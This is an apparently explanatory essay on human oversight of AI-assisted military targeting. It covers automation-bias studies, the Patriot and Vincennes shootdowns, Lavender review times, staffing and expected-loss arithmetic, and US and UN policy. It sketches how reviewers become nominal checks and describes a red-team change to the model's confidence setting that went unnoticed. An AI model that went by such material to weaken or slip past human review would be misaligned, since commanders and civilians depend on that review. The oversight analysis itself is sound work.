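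The result is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to a machine. It does not show how many mistakes they would catch, because the study compared approval rates for two sources of advice. A reviewer who approves fewer strikes on software's advice may be rejecting unjustified strikes, justified ones or both. Likewise, the higher approval that came with extra information is an improvement only if the additional strikes were justified. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A reader of the security blog also wondered whether participants behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them.

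People may also ignore the software. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* describes experiments with software that labels objects on a screen. In 2024, researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra gave participants simulated battlefield scenes and asked them whether to shoot. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre concludes that both optimists and pessimists may be wrong to assume that personnel pay attention to such tools. If they don't, the labels do little harm but also little good, and a commander who believes the software is preventing mistakes has a false sense of safety.

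### Patriot in 2003 and the Vincennes in 1988

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid, in units that customarily favoured the automatic settings. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms.

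The Patriot crew's mistake was an error of commission, but automation bias explains only part of it. The West Point cadets could check the advice against a picture of the plane, whereas the Patriot crew had mainly the symbols and data the system showed them. The electronic equipment that should have identified friendly aircraft had also failed. Even a more sceptical crew would have needed another source of information to find the error.

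On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected this output under extreme stress. But according to the US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the crew, rather than the system, identified the aircraft. Aegis recorded it climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code, while crew members reported that it was descending, and one associated it with a code used by Iranian military aircraft.

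According to the Navy, Aegis supplied correct measurements but did not label the aircraft as civilian, and the crew misread or misreported the data while expecting an attack. The case would be a clear example of algorithm aversion only if the crew had overruled a correct label. Telling them to trust the computer would not have helped much, because they believed they were acting on its information. A display that made it obvious that the aircraft was climbing might have helped more.

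A general instruction to trust or doubt the machine could therefore not have prevented both accidents. More doubt might have saved the Tornado, but the Vincennes crew needed to pay closer attention to what the system had measured.

### Reported review times for Lavender

The NZ Herald reports that Israel's Lavender system gives Palestinians a percentage score for how likely they are to belong to a militant group. The most widely repeated claim about human review of its output is that it took about 20 seconds per person, which the Israeli news site +972 Magazine reported in April 2024 based on interviews with unnamed intelligence officers. One officer said he used the time mainly to confirm that the target was a man. *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted by a reader on Schneier on Security, says that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the Gaza campaign and repeats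 the claim about review times, saying that many operators reportedly approved suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

Initial reports said that operators had only seconds to decide, which Kahn and colleagues consider "likely incorrect". Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they attribute how Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept. Other accounts describe a longer process. According to the NZ Herald, an intelligence analyst vets recommendations and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank, but this passage is about military objects such as tunnels and rockets, not people. JUSTICE (2026), a magazine of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, describes a "Target Room" where legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers revise suggested targets, and says that only a military commander can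 make the final decision to use force.

These accounts of procedure do not settle the dispute. A target can pass through several offices even if each person spends only a few seconds on it, and practice may have varied between units and months. Useful evidence would include how long reviewers spent on each case, how many recommendations they rejected and how many of the approved ones were wrong. What reviewers checked matters as much as how long they took. A reviewer who confirms only that the target is a man can catch the error if the system has found a woman instead, but not if it has wrongly scored a male civilian as a militant.

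An assessment should also separate commanders' choices from reviewers' mistakes. If a commander orders staff to approve everyone above a certain score, a reviewer who does so may not be biased. The Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of War* argues that some harmful strikes in Gaza may be best understood as reckless or intentional conduct. Better training for reviewers would not prevent such strikes. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) argues more broadly, from reports of Israeli practice, that such systems increasingly identify, select and nominate targets, and that this can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions with legal consequences.

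### An American targeter who kept pressing "accept"

Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who wrote the history of Project Maven, describes an American artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea of why the machine had flagged them. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) also reports her figures for Maven's capacity, which rose from around 1,000 targets a day before the system included language models to 5,000 afterwards. Manson argues that the speed of the process is quietly eroding the ability to verify or cross-check.

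Her account is about one man and gives no error rate. If nearly all the flags he accepted were correct, he may have done little harm. But he could not have known whether they were correct, because he did not see the reasons for them.

His change of attitude is the most informative detail, because the experiments could hardly have detected it. The West Point cadets finished the survey in a median of 12 minutes, and about half the advice they received was wrong. A targeter may spend months with software that is usually right, and each correct flag is a reason to check the next one less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. An update that improves the model could therefore make reviewers worse at catching its errors,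 so an assessor should test both the model and its reviewers again after each update.

### Whether review is becoming nominal

Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Kahn and colleagues are more hopeful and regard their results as initial evidence that people with training and practice can use military AI safely and effectively. Shereshevsky says legal scholars often assume without evidence that people defer to machines, and overlook research showing that people are reluctant to rely on them when the stakes are high.

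In both the Israeli and West Point studies, participants often declined to follow the software, which counts against the claim that people always defer to it. But people who fear that human review will be nominal usually have in mind a reviewer who must judge hundreds of recommendations while a commander presses for more targets, and no experiment described here tested that. Nadibaidze and colleagues make the narrower claim that people may not think critically enough about a system's output, and that this risk depends on the context. This fits the evidence better than a general claim in either direction.

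Training could plausibly help, but that depends on what it teaches. The Patriot crews had been trained, and the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found in 2005 that they had learned to trust the system's software, an approach that suited defence against heavy missile attacks. Kahn and colleagues warn that procedures could require staff to trust AI more than its accuracy warrants. The errors would then result from a decision by senior leaders, which testing individual reviewers for bias would not reveal.

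A headquarters can measure how well its own staff catch errors instead of relying on results from cadets. In an exercise, assessors can add test sites whose true nature they know to a normal day's work, without telling the staff which ones they are. These sites should include false flags and launchers that the software has missed. A second group should examine the same images without the software, because a launcher that only this group finds is evidence of an error of omission. The assessors should compare results from the first and last hours, and from new users and people who have used the system for months. Even if reviewers stop all of 300 false flags, their long-run miss rate could still be about 1%, and possibly higher if one tired analyst judged all 300 in a single shift.

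## Fitting human oversight to the time available

A headquarters that promises human oversight has to decide what a person will do with each recommendation, and then find enough people and time to do it. In the running example, the invented system flags 135 sites a day, 90 correctly and 45 wrongly.

### Approval, supervision and limits set in advance

Approval, often called "human in the loop", means that nothing goes ahead until a person agrees to it. Supervision, or "human on the loop", means that the process continues unless a person stops it. A commander can also set limits in advance, such as a region, a type of target or a maximum age for images, and let the software work within them without approval for each case.

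Approval and supervision differ most when staff run out of time. If one analyst has four hours and a careful check takes five minutes, the analyst can check 48 of the 135 flags. The other 87 stay off the commander's list under approval but go onto it under supervision, including about 29 that are wrong.

| | Approval of each action | Supervision with power to stop | Limits set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
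| Time | Enough to examine every flag | Enough to notice a fault and stop the process before it does harm | Mostly before the operation |
| Independent information | A recent image or report that the software did not produce | Signs of unusual behaviour, such as a jump in flags per hour | Test results for all conditions inside the limits |
| Competence | Can tell whether a building is military | Can tell when the system is failing | Can foresee how conditions may change |
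| Authority to refuse | May reject or postpone any flag | May stop the system without asking permission | May narrow the limits or withdraw approval |

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general framework for overseeing high-risk AI. It argues that people can intervene only if they understand when action is needed and have enough control to take it. An organisation that makes someone responsible for preventing harm without this understanding and control creates an illusion of control. In the example, an analyst lacks the understanding if they see only the software's own summary, and lacks the control if they recognise a school but need a general's permission to remove it from the list.

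The framework also covers oversight on longer timescales. An analyst might reject one flagged school, while an engineer who notices that analysts rejected 12 this month might withdraw the model from use on schools. An inspector could then check whether both followed the rules. The engineer doesn't need to do this work during an attack, so a headquarters that is short of time should not cut it first. Gaube and colleagues built their framework from earlier research and illustrated it with medical scans, so it doesn't show how many errors oversight would stop in a headquarters.

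US targeting doctrine may be moving from human approval towards human supervision. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a revision of the doctrine that the military approved in April 2026 but did not publish. According to the document, a human currently initiates actions, but a new chapter on the future envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns that relying exclusively on AI poses serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which is compatible with the document because the official was describing the present. But if the military did switch to supervision, a shortage of reviewers would let wrong targets through instead of delaying real ones.

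### How many hours the flags take

Reviewing the 135 daily flags takes 11.25 reviewer-hours at five minutes each, or 45 minutes at 20 seconds each, the review time reported for Israel's Lavender system.

Suppose careful review removes 80% of the false flags and 10% of the true ones, while hurried review removes 40% of the false flags and 20% of the true ones. These rates are invented, and a headquarters would have to measure its own.

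| Review | Reviewer time | True flags passed on | False flags passed on | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| Hurried, 20 seconds each | 45 minutes | 72 | 27 | 73% |
| Careful, 5 minutes each | 11.25 hours | 81 | 9 | 90% |

Hurried review stops 18 false flags but also discards 18 real military objects, so it helps only if a wrong target is worse than a missed one. Careful review takes 10.5 hours longer but stops another 18 false flags and keeps nine more real objects. Each extra hour therefore stops about 1.7 more false flags, which a commander can compare with other uses of an analyst's time.

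Daily totals don't show how many flags arrive in the busiest hours. One analyst can carefully review 12 flags an hour. If 20 arrive every hour for three hours, 24 will be waiting at the end, and the last will wait two hours. By then, a mobile launcher shown in the flagged image may have left. A headquarters that staffs for the average day will have to rush its reviews on the days when mistakes are most likely.

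Real operations are larger. General Michael Kurilla, who led CENTCOM before Admiral Cooper, said the command had built a system able to strike over 1,000 targets every 24 hours (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). Checking 1,000 targets for five minutes each takes about 83 hours, or 11 analysts on eight-hour shifts, which is not many for a command of that size. If a proper check took an hour (an invented figure), because someone had to read the reports and estimate who lives nearby, the command would need 125 analysts. Staffing therefore depends far more on how long a proper check takes than on the decision to have a check at all.

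### When to wait for another check

More checking prevents some wrong strikes but takes time, during which a real launcher may move or fire. An expected-loss rule compares the two. Another check is worth the wait if

p × d × H > (1 − p) × m × L

On the left, p is the probability that the flag is wrong, d is the probability that the check would reveal the error, and H is the harm of striking the wrong site. On the right, m is the probability that checking loses a real target, because it gets away or the reviewer wrongly rejects it, and L is the harm of losing it.

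Suppose a fixed building has been flagged but not yet reviewed, and one such flag in three is wrong, so p is 1/3. Careful review catches 80% of the wrong flags, so d is 0.8. It also rejects 10% of the right ones, and the building can't move during the review, so m is 0.1. The left side is then about 0.27H and the right side about 0.07L. The review is worthwhile unless losing the target would be more than four times as harmful as striking the wrong site.

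For a mobile launcher with a 50% chance of leaving during the check, however, m is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the check is worthwhile only if a wrong strike would be at least 1.4 times as harmful as losing the launcher. If a drone keeps watching the vehicle and reduces its chance of escape to 10%, m falls to 0.19, and the check is worthwhile even if a wrong strike is only half as harmful as losing the launcher. Staff can often reduce the risk of waiting, which is easier than agreeing on H and L.

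Engineers can estimate p, d and the rate of wrong rejections from tests, and intelligence officers can estimate how quickly launchers move. Neither group can measure H or L, because doing so means weighing civilian deaths against those of soldiers, or of people in a city that the launcher might hit. That is a moral and legal judgement for a commander who will answer for it. Lyngaas reports experts' view that nobody should ever let a machine decide how many civilian deaths are acceptable. Engineers can still make part of this judgement by accident when they choose the model's confidence setting, so the commander should approve that setting.

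The law of armed conflict limits the trade between H and L, so the formula can justify more checking than the law requires but not less. An attacker may aim only at military objectives, must do everything feasible to verify them, and may not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A commander who believes a building is a school that nobody uses for military purposes therefore may not strike it, however large L is. L also cannot include a vague hope of shortening the war. If H and L are equal in the case of the unwatched launcher, the formula favours an immediate strike, although one such flag in three is wrong. But a commander who had time for a check and struck without one would struggle to show that checking was not feasible.

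American policy already accounts for the risk of delay in one narrow area, the approval of counter-drone equipment. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo of 28 September that instructs commanders to weigh this risk alongside the risk of use. That is reasonable when a drone may be about to hit a barracks. But anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a task force, which could discourage refusals. The memo does not change the rules for using the equipment, and it would be a poor model for choosing buildings to bomb, where waiting an hour often does little harm.

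### The 1983 false alarm and nuclear decisions

In nuclear warning, deadlines are very short and a mistake could cause the worst possible harm. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported that it was a false alarm because the system was new, ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

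Like the analyst in the running example, Petrov judged alarms, while others would have decided how to respond. His reasoning also fits the earlier calculation in which most attack warnings are false.

The episode is weak evidence that a human in the loop will prevent disaster, though people often cite it for that purpose, because one success reveals little about how often other officers would have caught the error. Petrov later put the odds that the alarm was real at about 50–50, and suggested that colleagues with a purely military education might have passed it on. Soviet leaders might also have waited for radar confirmation before launching, so nobody can be sure that his report prevented a war. The case is better evidence for the value of independent information, since the Soviet command could check the satellite warning against radar, which clouds and sunlight could not affect in the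 same way.

Here, H in the expected-loss rule would be a nuclear war started by mistake. Even a small chance that the alarm is false would justify a check, unless the country could lose its ability to respond while it waits. Governments can reduce that risk long before a crisis, for example by keeping missiles on submarines that would survive a first strike. Their leaders then have less reason to launch on a warning alone.

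On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty and has no means of verification. It also covers only the final decision, not the sensors and software that would inform it. A president who ordered a launch after spending two minutes on an AI-written summary would still comply with the statement's wording.

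### Remedies when time is short

Checking a system's output against separate evidence has the best support among the available remedies. In 1983 radar was available to compare with the satellites, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had no working second source. The US Army's 2021 test also supports this, since people and the AI working together had higher precision than either alone. A headquarters can get such evidence by having analysts judge an image before they see the model's label. If that takes an extra minute per flag, it adds 2.25 hours of work a day. Analysts short of time could start with flags near homes and schools.

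Capping the number of flags analysts review each day protects the time for each check. Two analysts who can each review for six hours have time for 144 flags a day at five minutes each, so the commander should not expect more. If the number of flags exceeds the cap, the headquarters can use a stricter confidence setting. At the stricter setting in the earlier example, the 89 flags would take about 7.4 hours to review instead of 11.25, but the system would miss ten more military objects a day. The experiments with cadets and serving personnel did not compare light and heavy workloads over a whole shift, so they do not show how many errors a cap would prevent.

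A second review of the 90 flags left after the first careful review takes another 7.5 hours. If the second reviewer is as good as the first and their errors are independent, the false flags fall from nine to about two, but the true ones also fall, from 81 to about 73. If half of the nine false flags come from an outdated database that both reviewers trust, about five still get through. The second reviewer should therefore use different sources and should not see the first reviewer's verdict beforehand.

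Planted test errors show whether reviewers are still paying attention. If assessors add three sites a day that they know are wrongly flagged, they will have 300 results after 100 days, and reviewing those sites carefully takes only 15 minutes a day. The planted errors may also keep reviewers more alert. This is plausible because Lyell and Coiera's review found more automation bias when automation was consistently accurate, but the military experiments did not test it. The software has to remove every planted site before the list reaches the commander, and someone has to test that removal, because a planted site left on the list could be attacked.

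The simplest safeguard is a default of no action, under which a flag lapses if nobody approves it in time. For the analyst with four hours, this keeps 29 wrong sites off the list, but also 58 real ones. The default suits most planned strikes, because staff can return to a fixed target the next day, but not defence against an incoming missile, where doing nothing may kill the crew. For missile defence, a commander can set limits in advance, such as allowing automatic fire only at objects that fly like ballistic missiles and only outside the corridors used by friendly aircraft. Such limits also need testing, since the Patriot software classified the Tornado as a missile.

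### What American policy and the law require

The Pentagon's main policy on human judgement is Directive 3000.09, last updated in 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. Lyngaas notes that the directive leaves the meaning of "appropriate" open. It sets no minimum review time or acceptable error rate, so an assessor has to supply them, for instance by requiring five minutes per flag and measurements showing that reviewers stop 80% of false ones.

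The directive's scope is also a difficulty. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, it sets policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. A program that only ranks buildings for an analyst is not itself a weapon, so a review under the directive may not have covered it. A Pentagon official nevertheless cited the directive when CNN asked about the latest legal guidance on AI in war.

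The directive may soon change. In May, Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, told senators that it "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from Iran. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) then required an update within 90 days and a review every year. The 90 days ended by the end of September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

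The duty to take feasible precautions applies whatever technology a force uses. Lyngaas writes that the law makes commanders responsible for minimising civilian casualties as far as feasible, but sets no explicit limits on where they may use AI in choosing and striking targets. "Feasible" generally means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. Lack of time can therefore excuse a missing check, but less so if the commander caused the shortage by demanding more targets than the staff could review.

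Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that investigators looking into a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. Records like those described above would help answer that. A commander whose staff regularly caught planted errors has some basis for relying on their review, much more than a commander who never measured how well staff caught errors.

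### The UN talks and the positions of the main parties

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. Its expert group adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. ThePrint reported that a draft discussed earlier that year called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". The draft's wording adds "control" to the American wording, but how much judgment and control it requires still depends on the context.

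The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November. It gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether to make it legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules on a short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Support had been wider in the UN General Assembly, where 163 states voted in October for a resolution calling for negotiations and five, including the United States, voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges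 ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

The US government argues that existing law already covers these weapons. In a working paper of 4 November, it proposed five more years of work on a non-binding instrument, according to the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg, which cited Newsweek. It claims that states can adopt and update non-binding rules faster as technology changes, and that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians. The claim about speed is plausible, but states would not be obliged to follow the updated rules. The effect on civilians depends on error rates, which armed forces rarely publish.

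The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrict the rest. It is concerned that users who cannot predict or limit a weapon's effects will struggle to comply with the rules protecting civilians, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). In a working paper before the conference, the ICRC said the experts' draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, which states "can – and must" start. After the conference, it regretted a missed opportunity.

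Human Rights Watch also wants a binding treaty and had asked for a mandate to negotiate one within a year. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), its joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, blames years of stalemate largely on states that used the consensus rule to block progress. Verity Coyle, a deputy director at Human Rights Watch, criticised the outcome for failing to establish the steps needed to adopt new rules. In Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, she had urged the United States to adopt guardrails that assess proportionality and guarantee that its forces distinguish civilians from combatants. Those demands apply as much to a strike that a person approves on a program's advice as to one by an autonomous weapon.

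The Geneva talks concern only autonomous weapons, so even a binding treaty might not cover software that advises an analyst. For this reason, Dorsey and Bo urge regulators and militaries to look beyond autonomous weapons. They argue that people wrongly consider decision-support systems harmless because a human makes the final decision, even though speed, system errors and cognitive bias can distort that person's oversight.

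## What developers, strategists and cybersecurity specialists each contribute

The expected-loss rule uses estimates from engineers, intelligence officers and a commander, and the rest of an assessment depends on others too. Suppose the invented system's daily flags fall overnight from 135 to 90. Chance alone would typically move the total by about seven, so something has changed. A developer might suspect an update, a strategist might suspect that the opponent has moved its launchers before an attack, and a security specialist might suspect that an intruder has altered the confidence setting. Any of these could explain the drop. The version history, fresh intelligence and login records would help to distinguish between them, but different people usually hold each of these.

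### What each group knows

Developers know what data the model was trained on and how it performed in their own trials. They can tell a headquarters, for example, that the training images included thousands of farms but few walled compounds, or that the model confused water tanks with fuel tanks. They also know how the software produces a confidence score, whether anyone has calibrated it, and what an update changes. Retraining can alter every error rate, so it needs more testing than a new button on the screen. However, this knowledge may be split among several developers, such as the company that trained a language model, the company that built it into the platform and the military team that chose the settings.

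Strategists and planners know what consequences an error would have. A developer may count two mislabelled radar stations as equal errors, while a strategist may know that one of them warns the opponent of nuclear attack, so destroying it could look like the start of one. Planners also know how long a target stays worth striking, and can predict how the opponent will adapt, for example by parking launchers beside schools after the first strikes. Testers can use that prediction to decide which pictures to collect next.

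Cybersecurity specialists know how an attacker could get into the system and what traces an intrusion would leave. They know who can change the model, the database and the settings, and which accounts are normally active at night. They also see that an attacker could use automatic updates, which a developer may think of as a convenience, to reach the target list.

The assessment also needs information that developers, strategists and cybersecurity specialists don't have. Operators know which checks staff skip when they are busy, and the owners of intelligence data know when someone last checked an entry against an image. Lawyers know what the commander has to verify. Independent testers know how to design a trial that a weak system would fail, and they don't lose a sale if the system fails.

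### A sequence of meetings and tests

In this invented example, the headquarters wants to use the system in a new province. The first meeting takes place before anyone demonstrates the software. The planner states the decision, the losses to avoid and the time available, and mentions that most schools and clinics in the province have walls around them. The data owner reports that nobody has compared 200 of the 1,000 entries with an image for over a year, and agrees to start with those.

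At the second meeting, the developer says that the training data contained few walled compounds. This and the planner's remark about schools give the testers a reason to measure the system's performance on walled compounds separately. They set the pass mark before they see any results.

The test produces 45 false flags among 900 non-military sites, which matches the 5% rate the supplier advertised. But 20 of them come from the 80 civilian walled compounds, where children and patients are most likely to be. The false flag rate for these compounds is 25%, five times the advertised rate. The other 820 sites produce 25 false flags, a rate of 3%.

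At the third meeting, the planner proposes that the software stop labelling walled compounds and that analysts identify all 90 of them (80 civilian and 10 military) without it. At five minutes each, this would take 7.5 hours a day. The software had flagged 29 of these compounds, so analysts would still have to review its other 106 flags, which would take almost nine hours. The operators point out that this adds up to more than 16 hours of work, and that the two analysts have only six hours each. The headquarters therefore has to find a third analyst or screen fewer sites.

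The security specialist's red team changes the confidence setting through a contractor's update server, and nobody notices for two days. The developer adds a rule that two people must approve such changes. Because this alters the software, the testers repeat their tests on the known sites. Operators then work a full shift with planted errors, and the lawyer reads the measured error rates before advising on the system's use. The commander receives the results and any unresolved disagreements.

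Separate approvals would probably have missed the problem with walled compounds. The developer could have certified the 5% figure, and the planner could have accepted it without knowing about the gap in the training data.

The table assigns each question to people who can answer it. Anyone in the last column can pause the process. Only the commander can overrule them, and must do so in writing. The developer answers questions but cannot approve the answers.

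| Question | Who answers it | Evidence required | Who may stop the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decision does the output inform, and what could go wrong? | Planner | List of losses, deadlines and people affected | Commander |
| Where is the model likely to be weak? | Developer | Description of training data, known errors, version history | Head of testing, if records are missing |
| How old is the intelligence? | Data owner | Date and source of the last check on each entry | Data owner |
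| How often is the system wrong here? | Independent testers | Error rates for each kind of site, with the number of places and days | Head of testing |
| Who could alter the output? | Security specialist | Access list, logs and red-team report | Head of security |
| Could a mistake widen the war? | Strategist | List of sites with special meaning for the opponent | Chief planner |
| Will reviewers catch the errors? | Operators and testers | Results of a full shift with planted errors | Senior analyst |
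| Can the commander lawfully rely on it? | Lawyer | Written advice based on the measured errors | Senior lawyer |

### A disagreement about the network

Suppose the planner wants the system on the headquarters' main network, where flags appear ten minutes after an image arrives. The security specialist wants it on an isolated network. Staff would then carry new images to it every four hours, so an image would wait two hours on average.

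The delay hardly matters for buildings, but mobile launchers may leave before an analyst sees the image. If 20 of the 100 military objects are launchers, the system flags 18 of them. If half of those have left by the time the analyst looks, isolation would make nine flags a day arrive too late to be useful. The security specialist estimates that isolation would also cut the yearly chance of an intruder altering the target list from 5% to 0.5%. These figures are invented, and in a real headquarters both estimates would rest mostly on judgement.

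Neither specialist can settle how many lost launchers are worth a lower chance of a corrupted target list, so the commander has to decide. The record might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Planner's position | Isolation loses about nine launchers a day |
| Security specialist's position | A connection exposes the target list |
| What both accept | The delay hardly matters for fixed buildings |
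| Weakest evidence | How soon launchers move, and how likely an intrusion is |
| Commander's decision | Isolate the system, but admit launcher images through a one-way link, a device that lets data in and not out |
| Remaining objection | The link can still admit a malicious file |
| Reason to reopen | 30 days pass, the red team gets a file through, or most launchers stay longer than four hours |

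Staff can check the planner's estimate with fairly little effort by watching some launchers for a week. If most stay put all day, there is little reason left to believe in the link. The record also lets a later investigator see what the commander knew, and makes it harder for anyone to claim that nobody objected.

### Who gains from a good result

Suppliers know their products best, but they also have the most to gain from a good score, and they can choose which trial to publish or submit versions until one passes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* describes the Pentagon's current pilot programmes for comparing AI systems as vendor-led. It proposes that the Pentagon's AI office run a formal programme instead, with safety thresholds for purchases and a shared repository of benchmarks.

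Suppliers should take part in testing, because otherwise testers would have to rediscover weaknesses that the supplier already knows. The contract should require the supplier to disclose failed versions and known errors, but leave the scoring to others. It should also specify who must detect outdated data, since Palantir denied after the Minab strike that this was its job.

Commanders want a working capability soon, and may have promised it to their own superiors. If the head of testing depends on one of these commanders for promotion, a bad result becomes harder to report. The head of testing can instead report to someone outside the command, as long as the commander still receives the full results.

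Independent testers may lack access to the model, or there may be too few of them. The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic trials of major weapons and reports to Congress. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 staff to 46. He wrote in his memo that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that no law required and that hindered the rapid deployment of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

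Some of the office's work probably duplicated that of the armed services, which also run operational tests. But the services want the systems they test, and the office is valuable mainly because it is independent of them. Unless the lost posts were redundant, the office now has to oversee fewer programmes or examine each less closely. A draft of the 2027 defence bill from the House Armed Services Committee would create a central repository of test facilities, including academic and commercial ones, and allow regional test hubs. These measures would give testers more places to work, but AI tests also need people who can establish the right answers.

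### Arrangements in the United States and Britain

The Pentagon's AI office has tried using an exercise with users to find faults that developers might not recognise. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran the exercise, which examined language models for two possible uses in military medicine, summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions. More than 200 people, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, compared three popular models, according to the official account reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. They reported over 800 findings, which Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* (2025) describes as potential vulnerabilities and biases.

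That is about four findings per participant, but it is not an error rate, because the total does not include how many questions they asked. Some findings may also be duplicates or harmless. The approach would still suit intelligence summaries. An analyst who knows the province might notice that a summary has left out a school, just as a clinician can see that one has left out a dangerous allergy.

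Britain has concentrated on making named people responsible. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, is its directive on adopting AI safely and responsibly. By late 2025, according to the UK Defence Journal, each major organisation in the ministry had appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance with the ministry's ethical principles. The appointments make it harder for everyone to assume that someone else is checking, but they are not evidence that any system makes fewer errors. Officers who work inside the organisations they oversee may also share their colleagues' wish for new equipment.

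The directive also costs money to carry out. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record the warning that "Responsible AI is not free", and mention budgets for training, skills and technical assurance. Two years later, *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines practical difficulties in applying JSP 936. The ministry's Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook for practitioners. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, it covers a system's whole life and treats risk management as continuous.

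In the defence authorisation act for 2026, the US Congress directs the defence secretary to establish a central team drawn from several parts of the department (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*). The department's chief AI officer leads the team, according to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives June 2026 as the deadline for creating the team and June 2027 as the deadline for a department-wide framework covering performance, testing, security and ethical use.

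A headquarters assessing a system in 2026 therefore cannot count on common standards. Another part of the act, Section 1512, calls for a policy on AI security and a report on threats by 31 August 2026. Security specialists and testers will have to keep the two sets of requirements consistent, since a security fix can change a model's error rates and retraining can open new routes of attack.

### Whether a developer may limit military use

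The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is about how far a developer should control its customer's use of its technology. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology in Pentagon work, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

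Only part of this dispute is about reliability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and tests could support or refute that claim. The limit on surveillance would matter even if the model worked perfectly. Amodei accepted that the military makes operational decisions and said his exceptions concerned broad areas of use. Neither limit would cover the running example, in which a person approves each target.

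A developer has a reasonable case for setting such limits, because it may know of failures that the military cannot see, and a military at war may discount its warnings. But the military knows more about the conditions of use and can test the model on secret data that the developer doesn't have.

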